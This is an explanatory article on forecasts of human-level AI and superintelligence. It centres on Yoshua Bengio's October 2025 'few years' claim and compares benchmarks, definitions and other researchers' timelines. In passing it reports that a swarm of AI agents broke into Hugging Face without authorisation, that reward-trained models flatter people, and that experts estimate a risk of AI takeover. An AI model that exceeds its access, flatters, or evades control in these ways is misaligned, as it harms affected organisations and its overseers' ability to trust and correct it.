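# Expert Forecasts of Human-Level AI and Superintelligence, and Yoshua Bengio's "Few Years" Claim

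## What human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence mean in a forecast

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when computer systems will be able to do the mental work that people do. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) got its name in the 1950s, and their estimates have ranged from a few years away to never. One of the best-known recent forecasts comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI. In October 2025, Bengio wrote that the most advanced systems “could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years”. The Daily Beast reported the comment in *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

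Other researchers expect the same thing later, or something much bigger just as soon. To compare these forecasts, you have to know which event each one predicts. You can't tell from the usual names (human-level AI, artificial general intelligence or AGI, superintelligence), because researchers use them for very different levels of ability.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model, first to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet, then on tasks where a person or a program can score the result. A chatbot is a model that answers messages. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so it can open a file, run code, and use the results to choose its next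 step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can work as either.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts an agent into unfamiliar environments with no written instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal as well as reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It got the higher score with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), rightly points out that nobody uses a bare model in practice, and that the lower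 score is closer to a measure of the model alone while the higher one measures a whole tuned system.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would demonstrate only one kind of ability. In the Information Age article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the test measures fluid intelligence and leaves out many other parts of AGI. He says there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

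### How forecasters state a timeline

A forecaster who says "AGI by 2030" has left out how likely it is. Better forecasts spread probability over years. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), for example, Adam Khoja gives a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a company will have released a model that passes a stated score, and an 80% chance that this will have happened by the end of 2030. The remaining 20% covers a later release or none at all. Khoja's median forecast is the end of 2028, the date by which Khoja considers a release as likely as not, which is a weaker claim than predicting a release in 2028. For a group, the median forecast is the middle member's answer.

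Many forecasts are also conditional. The dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down by much, so a late arrival after an international pause wouldn't count against them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has a different kind of condition. It reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and the public. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Quoting "2050" alone leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. With that included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%), an approximation because the two medians may come from different experts.

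Bengio's statement that AI "could" surpass most people within a few years gives no probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% can honestly say it, and so can someone who thinks it is 70%. If it doesn't happen in that time, the statement will still have been true, though the outcome would count against anyone who had put the chance high. A forecaster who said "will" would be making a stronger claim, which the same outcome would prove wrong.

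### The thresholds, from the lowest to the highest

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, propose separating how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Most thresholds in use differ in one or both of these, and a few add another condition, such as cost.

Bengio's October sentence uses the word “most” twice, and each use makes the standard easier to meet. The comparison is with most individuals, who are not specialists. Most people can't read a chest X-ray or draft a commercial lease, so a system could beat them at both and still be worse than any radiologist or property lawyer. “Most cognitive tasks” also leaves out an unknown number of tasks at which the system may be very bad. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, and what counts as “most” depends on how they are weighted. Reading X-rays and dealing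 with email count equally as kinds of task, but email counts far more if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them.

Bengio has used stricter wordings elsewhere. In a statement for the US Senate from about 2023, he described AGI as generalist, autonomous systems that match or surpass people in “most or all knowledge work”. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), a set of slides for a conference of European financial regulators seven weeks before the October comment, defined AGI as at least human-level on *all* cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as superior to all humans. So the “few years” sentence is about something less than AGI as Bengio defined it.

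Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, defines AGI on a scale. The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. The comparison is still with an ordinary person, but the system must handle nearly all typical tasks rather than "most tasks". Legg proposes that a system first pass a broad suite of such tasks, and that teams of people then get full access and months to look for an ordinary task at which it fails. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI. Full AGI, which is higher on the scale, covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as new scientific theories.

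Critics have called thresholds like these both too low and too high. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that an earlier wording of Legg's, “better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks”, set a lower standard than the two had publicly set a year before. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects that authors call AGI a human-level milestone, set a standard that almost no human meets, and then report that AGI is far away. That second complaint would also apply to the “Einstein Test” of Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow founder, which is whether a system that had learned only what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Thresholds open to either complaint are still usable, because a forecaster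 may date any event, provided they describe it beforehand and keep to that description when scoring the forecast.

The LEAP threshold compares AI with good professionals rather than ordinary people. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in *every* primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Including every occupation makes the threshold hard to meet. A system that outperforms top accountants and programmers would still fall short if it outperformed good school counsellors or air-traffic controllers on only 80% of their non-physical tasks. Panellists are asked to forecast when more than half of the panel will *agree* that such a system exists.

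The idea of testing AI against whole jobs is older still. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Katja Grace and colleagues ask about two thresholds in this tradition in their large surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Unlike the thresholds described so far, both require machines to be capable of physical work, such as plumbing and nursing. Both depend on what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

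Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly forecast a much narrower event, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Roughly, a SAR exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The definition doesn't cover other work, such as law or bookkeeping. They care about this threshold because such AI could speed up the development of better AI. Their broader threshold is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and which they say could automate all white-collar work.

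Superintelligence is a higher threshold. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an “ultraintelligent machine” that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he added, such a machine could design still better ones. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The open letter that prompted Bengio's October comment is about AI that can “significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks”, as quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Superintelligence has to beat the best people, in most definitions by a wide margin, whereas TED-AI only has to equal them. Bengio was therefore commenting on a letter about a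 far higher threshold than the one in his own sentence, and readers can easily confuse the two.

### Scoring AGI as a percentage

Bengio also co-wrote, with 32 others, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt so far to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by studying which test results rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the score and is split into narrower tests worth a few points each. An AI that scores 100% in total is AGI.

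| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding text, sound and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
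| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores within each row are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements made fluently. It also got none for long-term storage because it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next. Developers compensate for the lack of storage by giving the model very long inputs, and for poor recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds “capability contortions” and warn that they can make a system look more general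 than it is.

A plain sum can hide a serious weakness, as the definition paper acknowledges. A system could score 90% overall but zero for storing memories, which would be a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages to address this. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the generalised mean is ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a strong area fully makes up for a weak one. As p falls, weak areas lower the result more. GPT-5's 57% becomes 49% at p = ½, and the result approaches zero as p does, because one of the ten scores is zero. The proposed measure combines the results over a range of p. According to a summary of the proposal, *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure, compared with a plain average of 58% (the figure in the first version of the definition paper).

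Uneven abilities, or "jaggedness", make any definition of AGI hard to apply. When a system is superhuman at some things and poor at others, a single score mostly reflects how those abilities are weighted. Whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or a quarter of the way there depends on how much one thinks strengths can make up for weaknesses, and no experiment will settle that.

The scores are also old. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models, but a year later the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures from the original table. The 57% score is therefore out of date as a measure of present AI. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott judged that ordinary engineering would probably close all the gaps except lasting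 memory, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja's forecast above uses this score, with the bar at 95%.

### A model that proves theorems and fails at office work

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that “AGI has arrived”, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra: “For me personally, I do think we're there.” The AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition. Its report cites OpenAI's figures for Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office workflows. Around the same time OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question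 about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a stronger internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

There is a decent case that Astra already meets the bar as Bengio words it. Few people can do research mathematics, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. The office result is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because 41.4% is the share of tasks completed, not a comparison with a person, and someone new to the software might do worse. But if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them, routine workflows make up a large part of the total, and it is less clear whether Astra qualifies. Readers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the bar has been met.

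Astra more clearly falls short of minimal AGI. Repeatedly failing one ordinary task that most people can manage is enough to disqualify it, however many theorems it can prove. Astra fails more than half of a set of office workflows, so months of hostile searching would surely find such a task. *A Definition of AGI* would give it almost no extra credit for the theorems. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics under that scheme, where the hardest tests are calculus, so a model that settles a famous conjecture gets the same mark as one that can do a first-year exam. All of Astra's gain over GPT-5 would have to come from other areas, such as memory and vision.

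Such a model falls well short of the LEAP threshold, which requires doing 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation better than a very good professional. It is even further from HLMI and full automation of labour, which also include physical work. It also doesn't meet the definitions of TED-AI or superintelligence, which cover “virtually all” tasks or fields. Being superhuman in one field, as chess programs were in the 1990s, is not enough for either.

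SAR is different because office work is irrelevant to it. A company might sensibly prefer an AI that is brilliant at machine-learning research but can't process an invoice. Lifland and colleagues still placed SAR in the future in November 2026, so Astra had not reached it. But AI doesn't have to reach these thresholds in a fixed order, and SAR could well arrive before Minimal AGI.

The Navier–Stokes example also involved two systems, one that produced the proposed proof and another that checked it. Every definition above is about what a single system can do, and there may be no single system that can match the combined best results of several models, or of a model and the mathematician guiding it.

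The dispute over Astra does not show that AI has yet to reach AGI, because people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing even if they had all the facts. OpenAI's definition is about economically valuable work, while the researcher François Chollet's is about how efficiently a system learns. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes both definitions but still argues that the dispute would be over if AI had really reached AGI.

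### One forecaster, two dates

The same spread of thresholds lets one person give widely different dates without contradiction. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to surpass typical people at half of all kinds of mental work by 2029 and at nine tenths by 2036, but to match good professionals in every occupation only around 2055. This forecaster would answer 2029 to a question about “most people at most tasks” and 2055 to one about every occupation.

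Uncertainty widens the gap between AI mastering most occupations and mastering all of them. Suppose there are 20 occupations, and a forecaster gives AI a 95% chance of mastering each by 2035, independently of the others. Then AI is practically certain to master most of them by then, but the chance that it masters all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 200 occupations at 99% each, the chance that it masters all of them is 13%. In reality the occupations are not independent, since one advance in memory or reliability would help with many at once, so the true gap should be smaller than in these examples. Forecasters disagree about how much smaller. The Decoder reports that Legg expects Full AGI only three to six years after the minimal kind, which implies that AI will master the remaining tasks soon after the ordinary ones.

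HLMI and full automation of labour describe nearly the same event, one in terms of tasks and the other in terms of occupations, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet researchers answering the surveys have put full automation decades later than HLMI. This gap probably has more to do with how people respond to the two wordings than with their beliefs about AI.

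## What Yoshua Bengio claimed and the argument behind it

Bengio's sentence about AI surpassing most people comes from a press release by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for controls on AI. The institute issued it to launch the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), has a misleading date of 27 March 2026 on the institute's website. The institute dates the Statement to 22 October in its newsletter, and the press was already quoting Bengio's comment in October 2025, so the "few years" run from then.

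In the remaining three sentences of the comment, Bengio writes that such systems could help with major global problems but carry serious risks, that a safe route to superintelligence requires AI that is “fundamentally incapable of harming people”, and that the public needs more say. Bengio uses the time estimate to show why the matter is urgent but doesn't explain it in the comment. His reasons for believing it are in earlier, longer texts.

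### What the sentence commits Bengio to

Bengio's claim is about "frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, whether or not they are for sale. AI companies keep some of their strongest models in-house, so the claim could come true before outsiders could check it. Because "systems" is plural, the claim arguably also covers a case where one system reads contracts better than most people and another plans projects better, though most definitions of AGI require a single system to do both.

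Bengio's word “could” doesn't specify a probability. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, he argued that people should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously because the harm might be so large. That argument doesn't depend on human-level AI being likely within a few years, only on the chance being large enough to justify preparing for it.

"Most individuals across most cognitive tasks" could mean that at most tasks, AI beats most people, or that most people each lose to AI at most tasks. These can differ because people are good at different things. Suppose there are only three people and three tasks, and an AI beats Ann and Ben at drafting letters, Ben and Cara at arithmetic, and nobody at planning. It beats most of the people at two of the three tasks, but only Ben loses at most of the tasks. The first reading, which compares AI with the median person one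 task at a time, is easier to test and probably the one most readers have in mind.

“A few years” is imprecise, but Bengio has used five years in similar passages. In 2023 he described the short end of his range as “say within 5 years”, and he used five years again in his September 2025 slides. Five years from the October 2025 comment is October 2030.

A fair test would require someone, well before October 2030, to list mental tasks from ordinary jobs and daily life, decide how much each one counts, and pay a random sample of adults to do them with normal tools and some time to learn. If the best AI systems that October still do worse than the median adult on half or more of the list, the forecast will have failed in substance, even though it said only "could". Failure at physical tasks, such as folding laundry, wouldn't count against it.

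Even a clear failure of the prediction would be only moderate evidence against a forecaster who had thought it likely to come true. Someone who gave the prediction an 80% chance in 2025 gave failure a 20% chance, and someone who gave it 30% gave failure 70%, so a failure would favour the more cautious forecaster by 3.5 to 1.

### From decades to five years

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, which he presented to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, Bengio wrote that he had previously thought human-level AI plausible somewhere between a few decades and a century away. His new range was a few years to a couple of decades. By human-level he meant AI “comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks”, which is close to the threshold in his October 2025 sentence, so it is reasonable to compare the two estimates.

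ChatGPT and its rivals had changed Bengio's mind. He told the senators that the science behind them was not revolutionary. Developers had applied far more data and computing power to known methods, and the size of the improvement surprised him. Such a surprise is a good reason to abandon an old forecast but a weaker reason to adopt any particular new one, so a range from a few years to two decades seems about right.

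Bengio agreed with Yann LeCun that researchers had mostly worked out the principles of intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning. Based on his own research, he thought a breakthrough on those parts could be close. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men for work on deep learning, thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients.

At least part of it came little more than a year later, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in a long private text before it answers. The following month, Bengio pointed to a jump from 35.5% to 97.8% on Blocksworld, a set of simple planning puzzles, in a paper for the Aspen Institute, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024). He wrote that the field might be “on the brink of bridging the gap to human-level reasoning”. In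 a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that o1 and its successor o3 had brought advances in reasoning, programming and abstraction that he and others had thought were “still many years into the future”.

Bengio's record as a forecaster is most persuasive here because he said in advance what was missing and shortened his estimates after it began to appear. But stacking imaginary blocks is a toy problem, and a model can master it while still being poor at planning anything that takes a week.

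The Aspen paper put AGI as little as "a few years or a decade" away. Bengio attributed that estimate to many leading researchers instead of giving it as his own, and added that nobody can predict scientific advances precisely. He had been blunter in *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'*, a University Affairs interview from around 2024, where he said that very disruptive advances were coming and that it was "impossible to predict when". The two statements are compatible, because someone can believe that something will probably happen within ten years or so without knowing which year.

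Bengio gave his most definite number in his September 2025 slides for financial regulators. He put the comment "human level within 5 years" with a curve of how long a task AI can complete, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Before the curve, he listed three main gaps between current AI and AGI. The first was reasoning, which he said had made outstanding progress but still had some incoherences. The second was planning and autonomy, which were worse than in humans but improving exponentially. The third was control of a body, though he thought AI could do major harm without it.

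That comment appears under the heading “Exponential progress on agency”, so it is mainly about planning and acting, not every mental ability. Reaching a conclusion about AGI also requires Bengio's list of gaps. If reasoning is nearly solved and planning reaches human level in five years, only robotics remains on the list, and robotics isn't a cognitive task in the usual sense. That conclusion depends on the list being complete. The longer list in *A Definition of AGI*, which Bengio co-wrote a month later, includes lasting memory, which isn't among the three gaps on the slide.

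The curve also doesn't show what length of task counts as human level. At the rate on the slide, one doubling every seven months, five years contain about 8.6 doublings, which would turn one hour into about 380 hours, or between nine and ten weeks of full-time work. People carry out much longer projects, so Bengio must have judged that an agent able to work alone for a couple of months would be near enough to human. Someone who wanted to see a year-long project first (about 2,000 hours) would have to wait for 11 doublings, or about six and a half years. Because the growth is exponential, a much stricter standard adds surprisingly little time if the rate holds.

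At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Bengio again gave a timeline of about five years, or longer if progress met a limit. In February he said that AI's abilities are so uneven that there may never be a single moment when AGI arrives. This is consistent with his October statement, which was about most tasks rather than all of them.

Converting his estimates into calendar years gives a clearer view of what moved.

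| Date of estimate | Estimate | Calendar years, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | A few decades to a century | 2050 to 2120 |
| July 2023 | A few years to a couple of decades | 2026 to 2043 |
| October 2024 | Perhaps as little as a few years or a decade (the view of “many leading researchers”) | 2027 to 2034 |
| September 2025 | Within five years, from the METR curve | By 2030 |
| October 2025 | Could be within a few years | 2028 to 2030 |
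| January 2026 | About five years, longer if progress meets a limit | 2031 or later |

Since 2023, Bengio has changed almost entirely the late end of his forecast range, moving it from the 2040s to the early 2030s and then omitting it from his shorter statements. The early end has remained five years away, which meant 2028 when he spoke to the Senate, 2030 when he spoke to the regulators and 2031 when he spoke at Davos.

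Bengio's five-year figure had a different basis in 2023 than in 2025. In 2023 it was the short end of a wide range, and he singled it out because he expected governments and scientists to need much longer than that to prepare. By 2025 he was extrapolating it from a trend. It is therefore not quite fair yet to object that human-level AI is always five years away, but sceptics will have a good case if he is still saying five years in 2029 and no system has met his standard.

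### Warnings without dates

In the autumn of 2026 Bengio spoke much more about danger than about timing. He was responding to a series of incidents. In the best known, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorisation. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), an essay for TIME, he called such incidents a “real-world preview” of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that people like him had long expected this, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The headline of a CBS News interview from 24 November quotes him as saying “We're racing towards huge dangers”.

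None of this amounts to a shorter forecast. On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers “real and imminent” and in the next sentence described the future as “uncertain and debated”. He gave the Council no year for human-level AI. In his FAQ, he had already explained how a danger can be imminent when human-level AI is not, because a system that can manipulate people or pay them to act for it could be catastrophic without surpassing them on every front. An agent that can hack into companies but can't plan a school timetable would fit that description.

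He came closest to a claim about ability in a blog post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which says that training on a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised gives models an encyclopaedic knowledge that “already exceeds any individual human's”. So for knowledge alone, Bengio thinks AI has gone well past his October bar, because it knows more than any one person, not just more than most people.

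### The report Bengio chairs

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, backed by about 30 countries. The report is more cautious about timing than his own statements. The 2026 edition describes a range of plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at about its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI begins to do much of the work of AI research.

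Bengio's five-year estimate belongs to the middle path, because his slides extrapolate the recent rate of progress. At Davos he also allowed for the slow path, with a proviso about progress meeting a limit. He put a date on the continuation of the trend and showed it to regulators, whereas the report sets out the paths side by side because the 100 people who wrote it disagree about the future.

The Aspen paper shows how Bengio uses the collectively written report. It opens by citing an earlier edition to show that AI's abilities had been rising steadily, with a pronounced acceleration in the last few years. Bengio then wrote “if these trends continue” and drew the conclusion about human-level AI himself. So when he or a journalist mentions the report and a date together, the report is evidence for the trend, and the date usually comes from Bengio or the researchers he has in mind.

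### The argument in numbered steps

Bengio has never published his case as a list of premises. The argument below is a reconstruction from the testimony, the Aspen paper, the slides and the later posts, and he might word some of it differently.

1. The tasks that AI can finish on its own keep getting longer at about the recent rate.
2. The skill behind that trend carries over to most other cognitive work.
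3. The inputs to AI progress (computing power, money and data) keep growing, and nobody stops development or slows it much.

*Conclusion: within a few years, AI surpasses most people at most cognitive tasks.*

A stronger conclusion, that superintelligence follows soon afterwards, needs one more premise.

4. AI speeds up its own development by doing AI research.

Bengio bases the claim about longer tasks almost entirely on the METR curve, and he says that the claim is an extrapolation. The trend also depends heavily on inputs such as investment. If investment collapsed in 2027, the curve would probably flatten, so it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of the two premises as though they were independent.

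Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives an 80% chance that the inputs keep growing and nobody stops, a 75% chance that the trend then holds until 2030, and a 60% chance that the skill carries over if it does. The probability that all three premises hold is then 36%. This is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because AI could also reach the bar in another way. The trend might slow down and still go far enough, or researchers might find a new method that doesn't depend on the trend.

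Bengio has offered the least argument for the step from long tasks to most mental work. The METR curve is mainly about software. On his slides he calls planning a “special form of reasoning”, which suggests a reason to think progress could carry over to other work. If planning is one general ability, a system that learns it by writing software should be able to use it to organise a conference.

Bengio's own description of training also gives some reason for doubt. In the September blog post, he explains that models learn to reason by trial and error on problems whose answers a developer can check. They learn to behave well through rewards from human raters, or from other AI systems that predict what those raters would like. Models trained with these rewards flatter people, because flattery often scores better than truth. Many ordinary jobs involve work without checkable answers, such as a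 manager's advice or a teacher's feedback, and a system could get very good at sounding right in this work without being much use.

The weak wording of Bengio's October sentence makes it easier to fulfil. Models already know more than any person, so they start with an advantage over the median person at any task where the main difficulty is knowledge. Even if skill transfers poorly, his sentence could quite possibly come true while AGI, as he defined it on his slides, remained out of reach.

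The Aspen paper cites better algorithms, more computing power and exponentially rising investment as the growing inputs. In the talk on catastrophic risks, Bengio said that companies have a huge commercial incentive to build agents that can plan, because they can't replace many workers without such agents. The slides give AGI's value as around 14 trillion dollars.

Bengio's forecast assumes that "nobody stops", but he is working to make that assumption false. He told the Security Council that the race between AI companies is "not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose. In the Aspen paper he wrote that the pace of AI depends largely on political decisions as well as on scientific advances. His forecast is therefore best read as conditional on business as usual, like the dates given by Lifland and colleagues. If governments halted the largest training runs, he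 would have succeeded as a campaigner, and his forecast would remain untested. A ban limited to superintelligence, as in the Statement he signed, might still allow the forecast to be tested, because developers could in principle continue up to human level and stop there.

AI research by AI comes in only after this point. In 2024, Bengio described what could happen if a company trained a system as capable at AI research as the best handful of people in its laboratory. Training it would take tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. The company could then run many copies of the system at once, which he estimated would amount to hundreds of thousands of automated workers in a field that had depended on a few exceptional people. Some experts he cited thought the step from AGI to superintelligence could then take between a few months and a few years. He warned that there was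 “no guarantee” of any of this. He returned to the subject with co-authors in a paper of September 2026.

The claim in the October sentence doesn't depend on such a loop. Given the other premises, five more years at the recent rate would be enough, and a boost from AI researchers would only bring the date forward. The loop matters much more for superintelligence, because even if the trend takes AI past the median person by 2030, AI may need many more years to pass the best people in every field. Someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth can consistently expect human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050.

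In the Senate testimony, Bengio gave an argument for superhuman AI, borrowed from Hinton, that doesn't rely on automated research. The argument is that computers have advantages over brains, so a machine that worked on similar principles to human intelligence would probably surpass it. Many connected computers can learn from different sources at the same time and share the results. In a few months, ChatGPT absorbed text that would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read. Programs can also copy themselves and don't grow old.

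These advantages are real, but they don't show when AI will reach human level. ChatGPT already had all of them in 2023, and Bengio told the senators in the same document that it was “sometimes unreliable” and lacked parts of reasoning. Speed and copying multiply whatever ability a system has. They would almost immediately make a human-level system superhuman in the amount of work it could do, but it might still take a long time to have a better idea than the best person in the field.

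## What other leading researchers forecast

By the autumn of 2026, Bengio's five-year forecast had become fairly moderate. Some well-known researchers and company heads expect AGI or superintelligence sooner, and others think today's methods won't produce either. The statements below are from the best known of them, with dates, and are ordered roughly from the soonest forecast to the latest.

| Person | Employer or role at the time | Date | Event | Forecast |
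|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center; OpenAI Foundation board | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if companies don't slow down |
| Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | Nov 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Superintelligence | “May happen” in the short term |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Jan 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years (2027 to early 2028) |
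| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Oct 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029) |
| Dwarkesh Patel (a commentator) | His own podcast | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Google DeepMind | Nov 2026 | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
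| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto (emeritus) | Aug 2025 | AGI | Five to 20 years (2030 to 2045) |
| Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs | Oct 2025 | Agents that can work like a hired employee | About ten years |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Princeton University | Apr 2025 | Transformation of the economy | Decades |
| Gary Marcus | New York University (emeritus) | Sept 2026 | AI superhuman at everything digital | Seriously doubts it by the end of 2027 |
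| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | Oct 2026 | Human-level AI | No date; needs a new kind of system |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | Sept 2025 | Human-level AI | No date; language models are a dead end |
| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | Mar 2024 | AGI | No date; the concept is too unclear |

Only four of the fifteen rows contain a probability. Altman's “may happen” is as hard to score as Bengio's “could”.

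### Forecasts that got shorter in 2026

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have little chance of controlling. He separately put the chance of AI taking over within the year at about 10%, the figure that made the headlines.

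*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also cited a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. A computer can check a proof, but much of "almost everything" can't be checked that way, so the mathematical results support his forecast only to the extent that the systems' skill carries over to tasks without such a check. His one-in-three estimate also means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year.

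Hassabis has shortened his forecast twice since the spring. In April he said AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) on the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). That moved the early end of his range from mid-2029 to late 2028 and the late end from mid-2031 to late 2029, so the late end moved more, as it did with Bengio. The longer trend is less certain because other outlets cite different figures from earlier in the year, as Kanchwala notes.

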